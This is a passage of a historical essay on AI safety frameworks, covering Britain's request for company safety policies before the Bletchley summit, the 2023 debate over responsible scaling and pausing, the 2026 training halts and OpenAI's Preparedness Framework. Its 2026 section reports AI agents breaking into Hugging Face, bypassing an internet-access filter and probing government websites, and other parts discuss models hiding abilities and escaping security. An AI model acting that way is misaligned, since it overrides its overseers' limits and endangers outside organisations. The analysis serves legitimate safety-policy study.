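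The reply is a much weaker excuse for the other two omissions. A company can say how much risk it would accept without being able to measure the risk precisely, and it can look for unfamiliar dangers without estimating probabilities. Companies may have had a less technical reason to keep quiet about their tolerance, since publishing any figure above zero would have meant admitting that they would accept some chance of mass death. Campos and colleagues thought regulators should set the figure through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, but wanted companies to publish their own until then.

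By February 2025, according to the same paper, no AI developer had done so. In December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies on 65 criteria and gave them low marks. The criteria came from Campos's own framework, so the marks partly measure how far companies were from following his recommendations. The criteria were also based on practices that other industries had taken decades to develop. The standard for risk tolerance was fairly lenient, though, because a company could state its tolerance in words if it did so clearly for each kind of risk.

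Estimating the probabilities remained difficult, and ambiguous evidence was among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

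## The British request for company safety policies before the Bletchley summit

On 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic published its policy, Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, updated Parliament on plans for an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Her written statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), listed five aims, including working out which "appropriate measures" individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. That month she also wrote to leading AI companies asking them to set out their safety policies.

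The government's final list had seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same seven had made promises at the White House in July. Anthropic had already replied by letter on 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The companies' answers were public by 27 October, five days before the summit.

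### Why Donelan asked and did not legislate

Donelan had no settled policy to turn into a bill. In March the government had published a white paper proposing five principles for governing AI, and more than 400 people and organisations had responded. She was delaying the government's reply until after the summit so that it could reflect its results.

It was also unclear what a good law would require. In its press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK Government acknowledged that frontier AI had no established best practices for safety. Officials also worried about stifling innovation and thought the companies could best judge which practices suited them. Donelan later wrote in the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that the approach "had to remain agile".

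Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar point in July, when they warned against writing immature tests into law. But they also wanted governments to be able to make companies comply, which a letter couldn't do. A company that sent Donelan a poor answer risked little more than embarrassment.

The government called the practice it most wanted to hear about "responsible capability scaling", a slight variation on the term used by ARC Evals and Anthropic. It did not explain where the phrase came from. The idea may have reached the government through Paul Christiano, who had done much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies and sat on the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce.

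By late October ministers were describing policies in which companies would say in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause. The press release added that "several" companies were already doing this, although only Anthropic had published such a policy.

### A menu of nine areas

Alongside the companies' answers, the government published a guide to what a good answer might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It covers nine areas, starting with responsible capability scaling. Six more correspond to promises the companies had made in July:

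- testing models, including by attacking them as an adversary would
- sharing information about models and their risks
- protecting the weights
- letting outsiders report vulnerabilities
- labelling AI-generated material
- researching the risks of AI

The government thought these would probably not be enough, so it added measures against misuse and checks on training data.

None of this was compulsory. The government described the guide as "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it was not meant as "government policy that must be enacted". It also warned that some measures might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

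### The practices for capability scaling

The section on capability scaling is demanding for a menu of options. A company following it would assess a model's risks, including unlikely but severe harms, before developing the model and again before releasing it. The company might repeat the assessment after fine-tuning the model or giving it new tools.

The company would also set "risk thresholds" in advance, meaning assessment results that would trigger particular actions. Unlike Anthropic's thresholds, which depended on what a model could do, these depended on how much risk a model created given the safeguards already in place. The government gave the example of a release creating an unacceptable level of risk of cyberattacks or fraud. This is closer to the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues wanted, although the government suggested no figures.

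Each threshold would come with observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. This is an excellent standard, and most of the language in the early frameworks would fail it. But the government conceded that nobody could yet write tests that would reliably catch every risk, so it suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and worrying surprises from more open-ended testing. People who agree about a test score may well disagree about a forecast, which would make it harder to agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

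For each threshold, the company would commit in advance to take certain further steps only if specific safeguards were in place. It would then assess the remaining risk, in case the planned safeguards proved too weak. It would inform the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing the model. The safeguards could vary with the step, from further training or internal use to a public release or publication of the weights, which is irreversible. The government advised companies to try small or reversible releases first.

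The commitment to pause follows from this rule, because a company without the safeguards is not allowed to take the next step. The government listed preparing for a pause as a separate practice. Companies would prepare to stop training runs or reduce customers' access to a model, warn customers that this could happen, and make contingency plans. Without such plans, a company would find it very hard to withdraw a model that its customers had built their businesses on.

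The guide also covers sharing risk assessments with governments and other companies. For accountability, the government suggested board approval of the policy, outside verification, and naming the individuals responsible for key decisions. It did not propose a minimum length for a pause or give any outsider the power to decide when one should end.

A company that adopted all of this would have fixed the main defect of the July commitments, which did not specify any test result that would require a company to stop.

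### What the companies answered

Anthropic had the easiest job because it had already published a policy. It summarised that policy and described the commitment to pause as perhaps its most notable feature.

OpenAI (2023) said it was still working on its policy, which it then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. It had announced a team to run it the day before the government published the companies' answers. The policy would cover cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. OpenAI avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much bigger. OpenAI did not yet say what its thresholds would be or whether reaching one would stop a training run.

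OpenAI also described an existing check, a Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft. The board had to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability threshold, and GPT-4 was the first model above it. But the board did not decide which models to train, so it couldn't prevent the company from creating a model that was dangerous even if it was never deployed.

Because OpenAI was developing its new frontier models on Microsoft's computers, Microsoft referred the government to OpenAI's answer on capability scaling, which relied on an unfinished policy. Microsoft also mentioned the joint board, whose processes the two companies had set up in 2021.

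Google DeepMind (2023) mostly described existing practice. Staff assessed the ethics and safety of models that might pose risks, and a council of senior leaders recommended whether to proceed. The company tested its current language models for harmful content and fairness, and was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous replication and help with biological weapons.

It was also exploring a new system, in which each model would belong to a risk category with its own recommended safeguards:

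1. Before training, staff would categorise a model by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models, leaving some margin for error.
2. During training, they would check that it was not doing much better than predicted.
3. After training, the safeguards for its category would apply unless an expert committee agreed to relax them.

Google DeepMind's approach was stricter in one respect than Anthropic's policy, which kept a new model at ASL-2 until a test showed warning signs. Google DeepMind would have assumed that a new model was risky and required evidence before lowering that assessment. But the company had not defined the risk categories and did not promise to use them.

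Amazon's answer was short, and was best on the physical security of its data centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues found in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (2023) that Amazon, like every company except Anthropic, had not published a policy on capability scaling. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz offered the charitable reading that Amazon was not building frontier models and so did not need a real policy yet. He found no content in Inflection's answer.

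Meta was a harder case because it intended to keep publishing its models' weights. It promised to protect unreleased weights, but Mowshowitz complained that it would not promise to withhold the weights of a sufficiently capable model, which he considered the most basic step. A safety framework can hardly work without that promise.

### Scoring the answers

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published their review within four days. A group of 15 researchers compared six companies' answers with 42 practices from the government's guide. They left out Inflection. A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met, and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people checked each score.

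| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data; it seems to have thought the question was only about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Policy unfinished, with no word on thresholds or preparations to pause |
| Amazon | 58% | Little on sharing information, and no commitment to outside audits |
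| Meta | 48% | Protection of weights and prevention of misuse |

The order of the three companies in the middle means almost nothing. The maximum score was 84 points, so OpenAI would have tied with the other two if the reviewers had raised their rating of one practice from "maybe" to "meets". Amazon was much further back, about 14 points behind those two, and Meta was about 23 points behind them.

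The scoring also gave every practice the same weight. If the seven practices for capability scaling counted as seven of the 42, they made up a sixth of the total. A company with no plan for dangerous capabilities could then have scored 83%, higher than Anthropic, by doing everything else well.

Some practices were also too vague to distinguish between the companies. All six got full marks for conducting research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers suggested making that item stricter. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's article thought the scores looked inflated because some companies did vastly better safety research than others. The reviewers could also judge only what companies wrote, which is a poor guide to what they do.

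They treated the guide as best practices that companies should follow, although the government had been careful not to recommend any particular combination of them. They found that none of the six companies met the one on preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model rapidly. Pausing a model already in use would require much the same ability.

### Soares's reading

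In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares argued that any progress towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk, and he would have given every company an F. He did not object to most of the government's requests, and he welcomed companies starting to say when they would pause. But the companies planned to keep scaling unless something went wrong, whereas he wanted them to stop scaling unless they had a very strong reason to continue.

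Soares also thought governments should not have to take a company's word that it was being careful. He proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate the risk each company created, which could help decide whether the company should be allowed to continue. Their estimates would have been very rough, since there were no past AI catastrophes to learn from, but unlike the companies, the actuaries would not have had a model to sell.

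Soares's best question was what would happen after a test found danger. If the leading companies announced that they could not safely continue, and small research groups were not far behind them, the companies' pause would provide a little time, and someone would need a plan for using it. The government's guide covered how companies should prepare for their own pause, but Soares had not seen a government plan for that situation.

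Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same article, judged the companies a little less harshly. He ranked OpenAI about level with Anthropic, and persuaded Soares to move Google DeepMind above Microsoft because Google DeepMind had explicitly mentioned help with a biological weapon, whereas Microsoft never brought up catastrophes of that kind. Gray also found it difficult to learn much from such documents. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another offered $20,000, but those figures don't show which company is safer. He thought a serious assessment would have to look at the companies' track records.

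Gray, Soares and the 15 reviewers used very different standards, but they all ranked Amazon and Meta lowest, and none of them ranked another company clearly above Anthropic.

### Amodei's speech

Dario Amodei presented Anthropic's policy at the summit on 1 November. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he compared AI to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost. He said companies therefore needed to test frequently and know in advance how they would respond, and he described Anthropic's safety levels as if-then rules for that response.

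He also gave practical advice to other companies. He had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months and written several drafts from scratch, while a co-founder had spent half of theirs. Security and testing teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Even then, preventing a released ASL-3 model from ever giving dangerous help with weapons would take "research breakthroughs", so Anthropic had committed to something it did not yet know how to do.

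Amodei called such policies "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law, because it was a first attempt and probably wrong in many ways. He hoped they would turn the best parts of several companies' policies into rules on testing and auditing, with proper oversight.

ARC Evals had made the same clarification to its own proposal the week before. This addressed a real worry that a voluntary policy could give politicians an excuse to do nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found the clarification very helpful. He thought that responsible scaling policies could be empty promises if they replaced regulation, but that the case for them as prototypes was much stronger.

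### What the summit agreed on testing

Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, Scully (2023) reported a more specific agreement among participants that frontier models should undergo safety tests before and after release. Participating countries would develop their own capacity to test models, "depending on their circumstances". Companies would support independent testing of their next models, and those attending promised to work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute so that it could test models before release.

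In July the companies had promised to let outside experts test their models, but they could choose the experts. A government institute has less reason to please them. But the agreement, as Scully described it, did not cover what would happen if a model failed. If the institute discovered a dangerous capability, the company would still decide whether to release the model.

### New commitments or disclosure

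The companies' answers on capability scaling contained very few new commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind called their answers updates, as did Microsoft in *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023). Scully wrote that publication formalised each company's position and allowed the public to scrutinise it.

| Company | Before the request | Answer on capability scaling | First framework of its own |
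|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy finished or nearly so | Summary of that policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Joint board reviews releases | Promise of a policy | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Internal ethics and safety reviews | Existing reviews, and a possible system of risk categories | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | Joint board reviews releases | Reference to OpenAI's promise | February 2025 |
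| Amazon | July commitments | No policy | None before the Seoul summit of May 2024 |
| Meta | July commitments | No policy | None before the Seoul summit of May 2024 |

The request can't have prompted Anthropic's policy, because Amodei had already been working on it for months. OpenAI is the company most likely to have acted because of the request. It announced its team just before the answers came out, so the summit may well have given it a deadline. But ARC Evals had begun discussing such policies with several companies before Donelan's letter, and OpenAI might have published one in December anyway.

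The request may have had more effect on Google DeepMind's vocabulary. In October 2024, its safety team wrote that its framework followed "the approach of responsible capability scaling", the British government's phrase (Google DeepMind, 2024). Microsoft took much longer to produce a policy that did not depend on OpenAI's. It published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) sixteen months after answering Donelan, and after joining the Seoul pledges.

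Disclosure was still useful. In July outsiders had only a shared list of promises, but by November they had each company's answers to the same questions. They could see that one company had a rule for stopping, another had promised to write one, and Meta would not rule out publishing the weights of a dangerous model. In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz called the push for these policies an area of "strong substance", because people could now press individual companies to do better or ask governments to step in.

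## Responsible scaling in the debate over pausing AI

The protest group PauseAI called a demonstration at Bletchley Park for 1 November 2023, the day Amodei presented Anthropic's policy inside. The protesters wanted AI companies to stop building more powerful models immediately, while Amodei wanted them to stop if a test found a dangerous ability and the safeguards for it did not exist yet. From October to December, researchers and campaigners argued over whether such a conditional pause was a step towards stopping dangerous development or a way to avoid it. Much of the argument took place in essays and comment threads on AI safety forums.

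### The case for a pause with a trigger

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the most confident case for responsible scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into such a policy. He reasoned that a government can enact a responsible scaling policy, but a general call to pause doesn't specify what the government should do. He also claimed that nobody really liked the six-month pause proposed in the March letter.

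Hubinger thought companies and governments would give up future gains more readily than present ones. An RSP puts its strictest limits on models that do not exist yet, so a company can agree to it now without giving up much. If most companies signed up, governments would only have to deal with the few that had not, and he thought governments were good at that.

His plan relied on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation shows whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself. Hubinger believed that evaluators could already do this reliably, given fine-tuning and careful engineering. A safety evaluation shows whether the model would try, and nobody knew how to do that reliably. He imagined events going roughly like this:

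1. Companies promise to stop at certain levels of capability until they meet certain safety targets.
2. While models are weak, capability evaluations are enough, because a model that can't take over is no takeover threat whatever it wants.
3. Governments turn the companies' policies into law.
4. Before models become capable of a takeover, researchers learn to understand their inner workings well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions.
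5. If researchers have not managed this, the law blocks further scaling until they do.

The fourth step was an unsolved problem, and Hubinger wanted every policy to include an explicit placeholder for the missing test. He sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop but considered that unrealistic for now. He thought the best way to get one was still an RSP, with thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

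In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano thought a global, lasting and enforced pause, including limits on making some computer hardware, would reduce risk further than even very good RSPs. But he expected it to be costly and politically difficult. He was less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West, because chips would keep piling up, letting developers catch up faster afterwards, and some work would move to countries with laxer rules.

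Christiano thought a company could defensibly continue developing AI for now if it had a good plan for noticing and responding to danger. He did not think voluntary policies were enough, and wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. Beth Barnes, whose team had proposed RSPs, agreed with almost all of this in the discussion of Christiano's essay. She added that continuing was not sensible for the world, even if it was defensible for one company. She saw perhaps a one in a thousand chance that better tools and fine-tuning could overcome the key limitations of existing models. She said that if she ran the world, she would not be scaling up these models or publishing their weights.

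Holden Karnofsky had spent months promoting RSPs, and people kept asking him whether he also wanted a pause. He answered in *We're not ready* (2023), where he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him. Given that most people disagreed with him, he considered RSPs a "robustly good compromise". He was unsure about a partial pause, which he thought might backfire, especially if it ended at a bad moment.

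Christiano, Barnes and Karnofsky all thought the world would be safer if everyone really stopped. They disagreed with the pause campaigners mainly about what was achievable and what people should publicly ask for when the best policy looks out of reach.

### The campaigners

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from October, argued that scaling itself was the danger. Most AI research, such as work on cancer detection, has nothing to do with scaling, and the paper attributed the extreme risks to the few companies trying to surpass human performance. On this view, a policy on how to scale responsibly already accepts the scaling that creates the danger.

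PauseAI wanted rules to apply earlier than an RSP would. In *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* (2023), it demanded regulation and hardware restrictions that take effect before training starts, because it is hard to keep a finished model from spreading. An RSP relies on tests during and after training, so a dangerous model might already exist when they detect the danger. Anthropic's safety buffer was meant to prevent this.

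The protests of 21 October took place in several countries. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), which paid for pro-pause billboards in London, also publicised a new group called Control AI and a British poll by YouGov. In the poll, 60 per cent of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74 per cent thought it crucial to stop AI from exceeding human abilities. Control AI was campaigning for such limits, and survey respondents do not have to weigh the drawbacks of a ban they endorse. Still, the figures make it harder to dismiss the campaigners as a fringe.

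Control AI, which had formed that month, campaigned directly against RSPs. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes them as "ostensibly cautious" policies that would let companies scale without limits. The group claims that it reversed an official endorsement of scaling policies, kept them out of the summit's communiqué, and made the topic front-page news. It also reports that the prime minister refused to use the term when explicitly asked to.

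This is the group's own account, and the group gives no evidence that its campaign caused these results. At most, the campaign kept a slogan out of a diplomatic text. The British government had not abandoned the idea, since its guide to safety practices still began with "responsible capability scaling".

### The objection to the name

Several critics thought the name "responsible scaling policy" presupposed that scaling could be responsible. Joe Collman, commenting on Hubinger's essay, compared it to "responsible fishing policy", which implies that fishing can be responsible and will go on. He suggested "responsible training and deployment policy" instead. Oliver Habryka, in *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (2023), was wary of the term because he had seen other terms in the field redefined, including "AI alignment". He also thought people were confusing the one real policy,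 Anthropic's, with the ideal one that ARC Evals had in mind, so that a defender could answer criticism of Anthropic's policy by describing the ideal.

Christiano largely accepted the criticism of the name. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company creating a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not behaving responsibly, and he worried that the word might give false reassurance. But he saw some use in it, because a company that claims to be responsible has to defend the claim. He cared more about whether developers specified which abilities required which protections.

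Zvi Mowshowitz, who published a review of the companies' policies in December, suggested "conditional pause commitments" as an alternative name. It would have been more informative, and harder for a company to keep using after dropping the pause. None of the three companies adopted it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind left "scaling" out of the titles of their policies, though OpenAI had given a technical reason for avoiding the word.

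### What the tests might miss

A more serious objection was that a company can respond only to dangers it notices. In the discussion of ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies*, one reader argued that tests could show that a model was dangerous but, without a fundamental breakthrough, could never show that it was safe. Habryka feared that companies would define measures of safety, train their models to do well on those measures, and then scale up models that only looked safe.

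Another reader replied that the policies mostly tested what models could do, and that a model trained to predict text would find it very hard to hide its abilities on purpose. He was 95 per cent confident of this. His critic answered that evaluators could be wrong without being deceived, for instance if a model behaved well only because it had never had the resources to do otherwise. The first reader conceded that the public as a whole was probably far better than evaluators at discovering what a model could do.

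Hubinger answered that evaluators would eventually have to prove they understood a model well enough to notice problems nobody had thought to test for. When critics pointed out that no method for doing this existed, he said that every plan for making AI safe assumed the solution to some unsolved problem, and invited them to describe a better plan. That is a fair reply to critics with a rival plan, but it is less effective against those who want companies to stop until a plan exists, because they aren't relying on the missing method.

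Hubinger also thought it mattered little which dangerous abilities evaluators measured, because most such abilities should improve together. He said researchers could check this. Anthropic took a rather different view in 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels.

One commenter worried that demanding concrete safety tests could produce a mass of numbers that made everyone feel better informed than they were. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where researchers had run a great many experiments on attention by changing the number of green blocks on a screen and measuring reaction times, yet many would privately admit that they still had no idea what attention was. Hubinger replied that he had been explicit about which tests did not exist yet, but the commenter's concern was that policymakers who saw the numbers would not remember this.

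Christiano wrote that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold, because clear signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe. A reader called this "wild" in the comments. At the time, the reader thought even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60 to 50 per cent, a reduction of a sixth. The reader withdrew that estimate in March 2026.

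Christiano and the reader turned out to be imagining different things. Christiano was assuming international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to take part. The tests would have to flag more than 90 per cent of unsafe systems, though they would not have to classify every system correctly. If a flag led to a stop lasting many years, he thought researchers could put about a thousand times as much effort into safety as they would in a hurry. The reader's estimate of how much the risk would fall rose a little, from about 13 per cent to about 20.

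The tenfold figure therefore describes a worldwide system of enforced stops, not the voluntary policies of 2023. Christiano thought such a system would need a great deal of political will, though less than an immediate moratorium. He credited Anthropic's actual policy with a meaningful reduction in risk but gave no number. People who disagreed about the figure also disagreed about how hard it is to make an AI system safe, and no policy document could settle that question.

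### Companies as authors and judges

The first commenter on Hubinger's essay set out what a good RSP would contain: specific tests for specific abilities, a score at which the company would stop, and safeguards with reasons to expect them to work. The commenter found little of this in Anthropic's policy, and summarised its plan for ASL-4, the level after next, as "please trust us to figure it out later". Another reader replied that nobody knew how to write a policy that met this standard. The commenter claimed to be able to improve on Anthropic's policy in a week or two with some advice, but said this was beside the point. If no one could write a good enough policy, the commenter argued, supporters of RSPs should tell governments so and ask for the power to stop companies in an emergency.

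Collman wanted Anthropic to define ASL-4 immediately. He thought that if the company waited, it would choose the strictest standard it could meet while still scaling, which might not be strict enough to be safe. Hubinger replied that any definition written in 2023 would be easy to game, because nobody had a good measure of how well researchers understood a model. Anthropic never published a full definition.

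Collman also suggested that each company publish two sets of rules, one it would follow alone and a stricter one it would follow if others agreed to do the same. The difference between them would show how much safety was being lost to competition. Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in February 2026, when it also weakened its binding rules by dropping its pledge to pause.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic a good deal of credit, especially for planning its finances around a possible pause, but he assumed that the people applying the policy would be under great pressure. He noticed that it set firm conditions for releasing a model and much weaker ones for training it. Training would stop only if security was inadequate, which Anthropic could fix at any time, regardless of its test results. He also thought that if a model on sale proved more capable than expected, Anthropic should shut it down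 before holding a meeting, rather than after.

He was more forgiving of the rule that let Anthropic decide an alarm had been false. He wrote that a company could easily abuse the rule, but that staff would avoid raising alarms if nobody could ever cancel one.

He had no such sympathy for clauses that let a company continue because a rival was behaving worse, since every company could say that about another. He thought a company that decided to race ahead should have to break its own policy openly. The first commenter on Hubinger's essay, though generally hostile, thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would abandon its rules if someone else was about to cause a catastrophe.

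Christiano agreed that the process needed effective independent oversight, though he regarded board approval of changes as much better than nothing. He also wanted audits that would let people check Anthropic's security. Hubinger wanted companies to commit to using an external auditor. So the defenders mostly shared this objection and treated it as a list of things to fix. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, by contrast, Simeon Campos expected the format to do harm by default unless it changed.

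### The moratorium and ARC's correction

Critics worried most that RSPs would use up the political support for something stronger. Policymakers might hear that industry had found a responsible way to continue and conclude that they did not need to act. The first commenter on Hubinger's essay argued that the chances of a moratorium depended partly on what respected groups said about it, so ARC Evals and Anthropic made one less likely each time they called it unrealistic.

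The critics had some evidence for this. In a 6 October 2023 podcast quoted by a commenter, Amodei called stopping one of two extreme positions and said it "doesn't make much sense to me". The original ARC Evals text called RSPs "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it was too early to worry. This framing made pause advocates look like one of two unreasonable camps, although Barnes herself would have paused if she could.

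Hubinger replied that he was glad people were making strong demands and only wanted to make them more concrete, though his title suggested that the others were doing it wrong, as a reader pointed out. Christiano replied that he believed the policies would make regulation easier by giving officials existing practices to build on, and that he had mostly seen people discuss them where the likely alternative was less action. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they made regulation harder. Karnofsky also acknowledged the danger that governments would do nothing, or would write the existing policies into law and stop there.

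ARC Evals revised its text on 26 October. Its reassurance about regulation was only one of several changes:

| Original text | Text after 26 October |
|---|---|
| RSPs are "a pragmatic middle ground" | RSPs have "broad appeal" to both groups |
| They are among the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major catastrophe | Wide adoption of good ones would reduce the risk significantly, but voluntary commitments will not be enough |
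| Adopting one should reliably show that a developer "will in fact identify" when scaling is too dangerous | Adopting one should "ideally" show how likely the developer is to do so |

In a footnote, METR explains that readers had worried about people mistakenly thinking that RSPs were a good substitute for regulation, or that a conditional pause was a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. METR adds that views on both subjects varied within its team. The revision kept the definition of an RSP and the exception for reckless rivals, but removed the suggestion that people who wanted a moratorium held an extreme position.

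Critics still wanted more, and one reader of Christiano's essay thought his remark about a global pause needed to be "shouted from the rooftops". Another replied that movements suffer when they require experts to campaign for the theoretical ideal, as if climate scientists all had to call for the end of capitalism. A third suggested stating the ideal once in every serious proposal and then arguing for something achievable. Mowshowitz thought communication could decide whether the whole effort did good or harm. He called Amodei's statement at the summit, that RSPs were a prototype for regulation, a huge step in the right direction.

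### Evidence that could have settled it

Some of the disagreement was about facts, and people on both sides said what evidence would count. Christiano thought it mattered whether RSPs made regulation easier or harder. Lawmakers could build on the companies' rules and demand more, or cite them as a reason not to regulate the industry.

A commenter on Hubinger's essay proposed a simpler check: whether any company will commit to a condition it doesn't already expect to meet. If none will, the commenter argued, RSPs are "a means to avoid pausing". Anthropic passed this test on paper in 2023 by promising ASL-3 safeguards that it did not yet know how to build. The test becomes harder when a company reaches the threshold without the safeguards and its rivals continue.

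The useful evidence in the dispute about evaluations would be whether tests or an accident gave the first warning of danger. If tests did, and the company stopped before anything went wrong, that would support Hubinger and Christiano. The critics would have a point if an accident came first, although a small accident followed by a stop would still be much better than a catastrophe.

None of this evidence existed in December 2023, when no company had yet reached a threshold that required it to stop. Even complete records would not show whether a moratorium would have been possible if ARC Evals and Anthropic had campaigned for one.

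### The halts of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work. One halt came close to what the defenders had described, because OpenAI held back part of its work at a threshold it had set in advance while it improved its protections. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

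The warning came partly from the threshold and partly from a break-in in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The break-in seems to have been the main cause of the training pause, though the concern about Astra's abilities arose in the same weeks.

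An incident also prompted OpenAI's broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Neither news agency described a capability threshold as the cause.

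Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, so an incident probably prompted these measures too. Amodei called the company's delay of early training in November proactive, so it had no such trigger.

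These events support the critics on one important point, that testing whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer, does not show whether it will do so when it shouldn't. Hubinger had considered capability evaluations reliable and safety evaluations impossible for the time being, and most of the trouble in 2026 came from things models did without being asked. Mowshowitz correctly warned in 2023 that running the tests would itself become dangerous at some point.

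The same events are evidence against the idea that companies would never interrupt their work. They did so several times, at some loss to themselves, before anything close to a catastrophe had happened. They may have acted more quickly because they had spent three years writing down when they ought to stop, but fear of regulators or of another embarrassing break-in could explain their speed equally well. The halts of August and September followed specific problems that staff could work on, so they do not show that a company would stop for years because it could not build a safeguard, which some of the 2023 proposals would have required.

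Anthropic's November delay fits neither side's expectations very well. Hubinger had thought that companies would not give up present value for a pause without a trigger, but Anthropic, his employer, then postponed training for six weeks without one. The delay was also far shorter than the six months the March letter had asked for, and Anthropic alone decided when it would end.

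## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. The framework called for the company to rate each model from Low to Critical for four kinds of danger, and the ratings would determine whether it could release the model or keep developing it. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, under a later version of the framework.

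### The Preparedness team and the board crisis

OpenAI announced Preparedness, the team behind the framework, on 26 October 2023 in its update for the Bletchley summit. The team would identify and track severe risks from frontier models. OpenAI already had a team called Superalignment, which was trying to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI planned to give that team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. This division of labour may explain why the framework has so little on whether a model would do dangerous things of its own accord.

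By 6 December the planned Risk-Informed Development Policy had its final name, the Preparedness Framework, and much of its final content. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a Senate forum on AI that the company would track cybersecurity, CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy. It would also set thresholds that changed how it secured, developed and released its models, and create an internal advisory body. Mądry wanted to move the discussion of catastrophe from hypothetical scenarios to measurements.

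Between these two dates, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned as chief executive within days. Neither the October update nor Mądry's statement mentions the board. In the December text, OpenAI gave the board the power to reverse management's decisions and promised to send it the relevant documents without being asked, though the text does not mention the crisis.

The crisis may have led OpenAI to give the board a role in the framework, as the timing fits, but OpenAI may also have planned that role all along. Although the two earlier documents didn't mention it, they were summaries and also left out the chief executive's final say. The crisis can't explain the choice of the four dangers, because OpenAI had already listed them in October.

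### Four dangers and four ratings

OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. It rated each of the four dangers separately, because a model can improve quickly in one area and slowly in another. A high rating in any one area triggered the rules.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or helps someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the most serious biological agents; or enables anyone at all to create a known one; or, connected to equipment, makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
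| Model autonomy | Does open-ended, unfamiliar machine-learning work on a company's real code, of a kind that would be a significant step towards models improving themselves | Supports and copies itself in the outside world with minimal instruction; or can escape past OpenAI's existing security; or does AI research entirely on its own |
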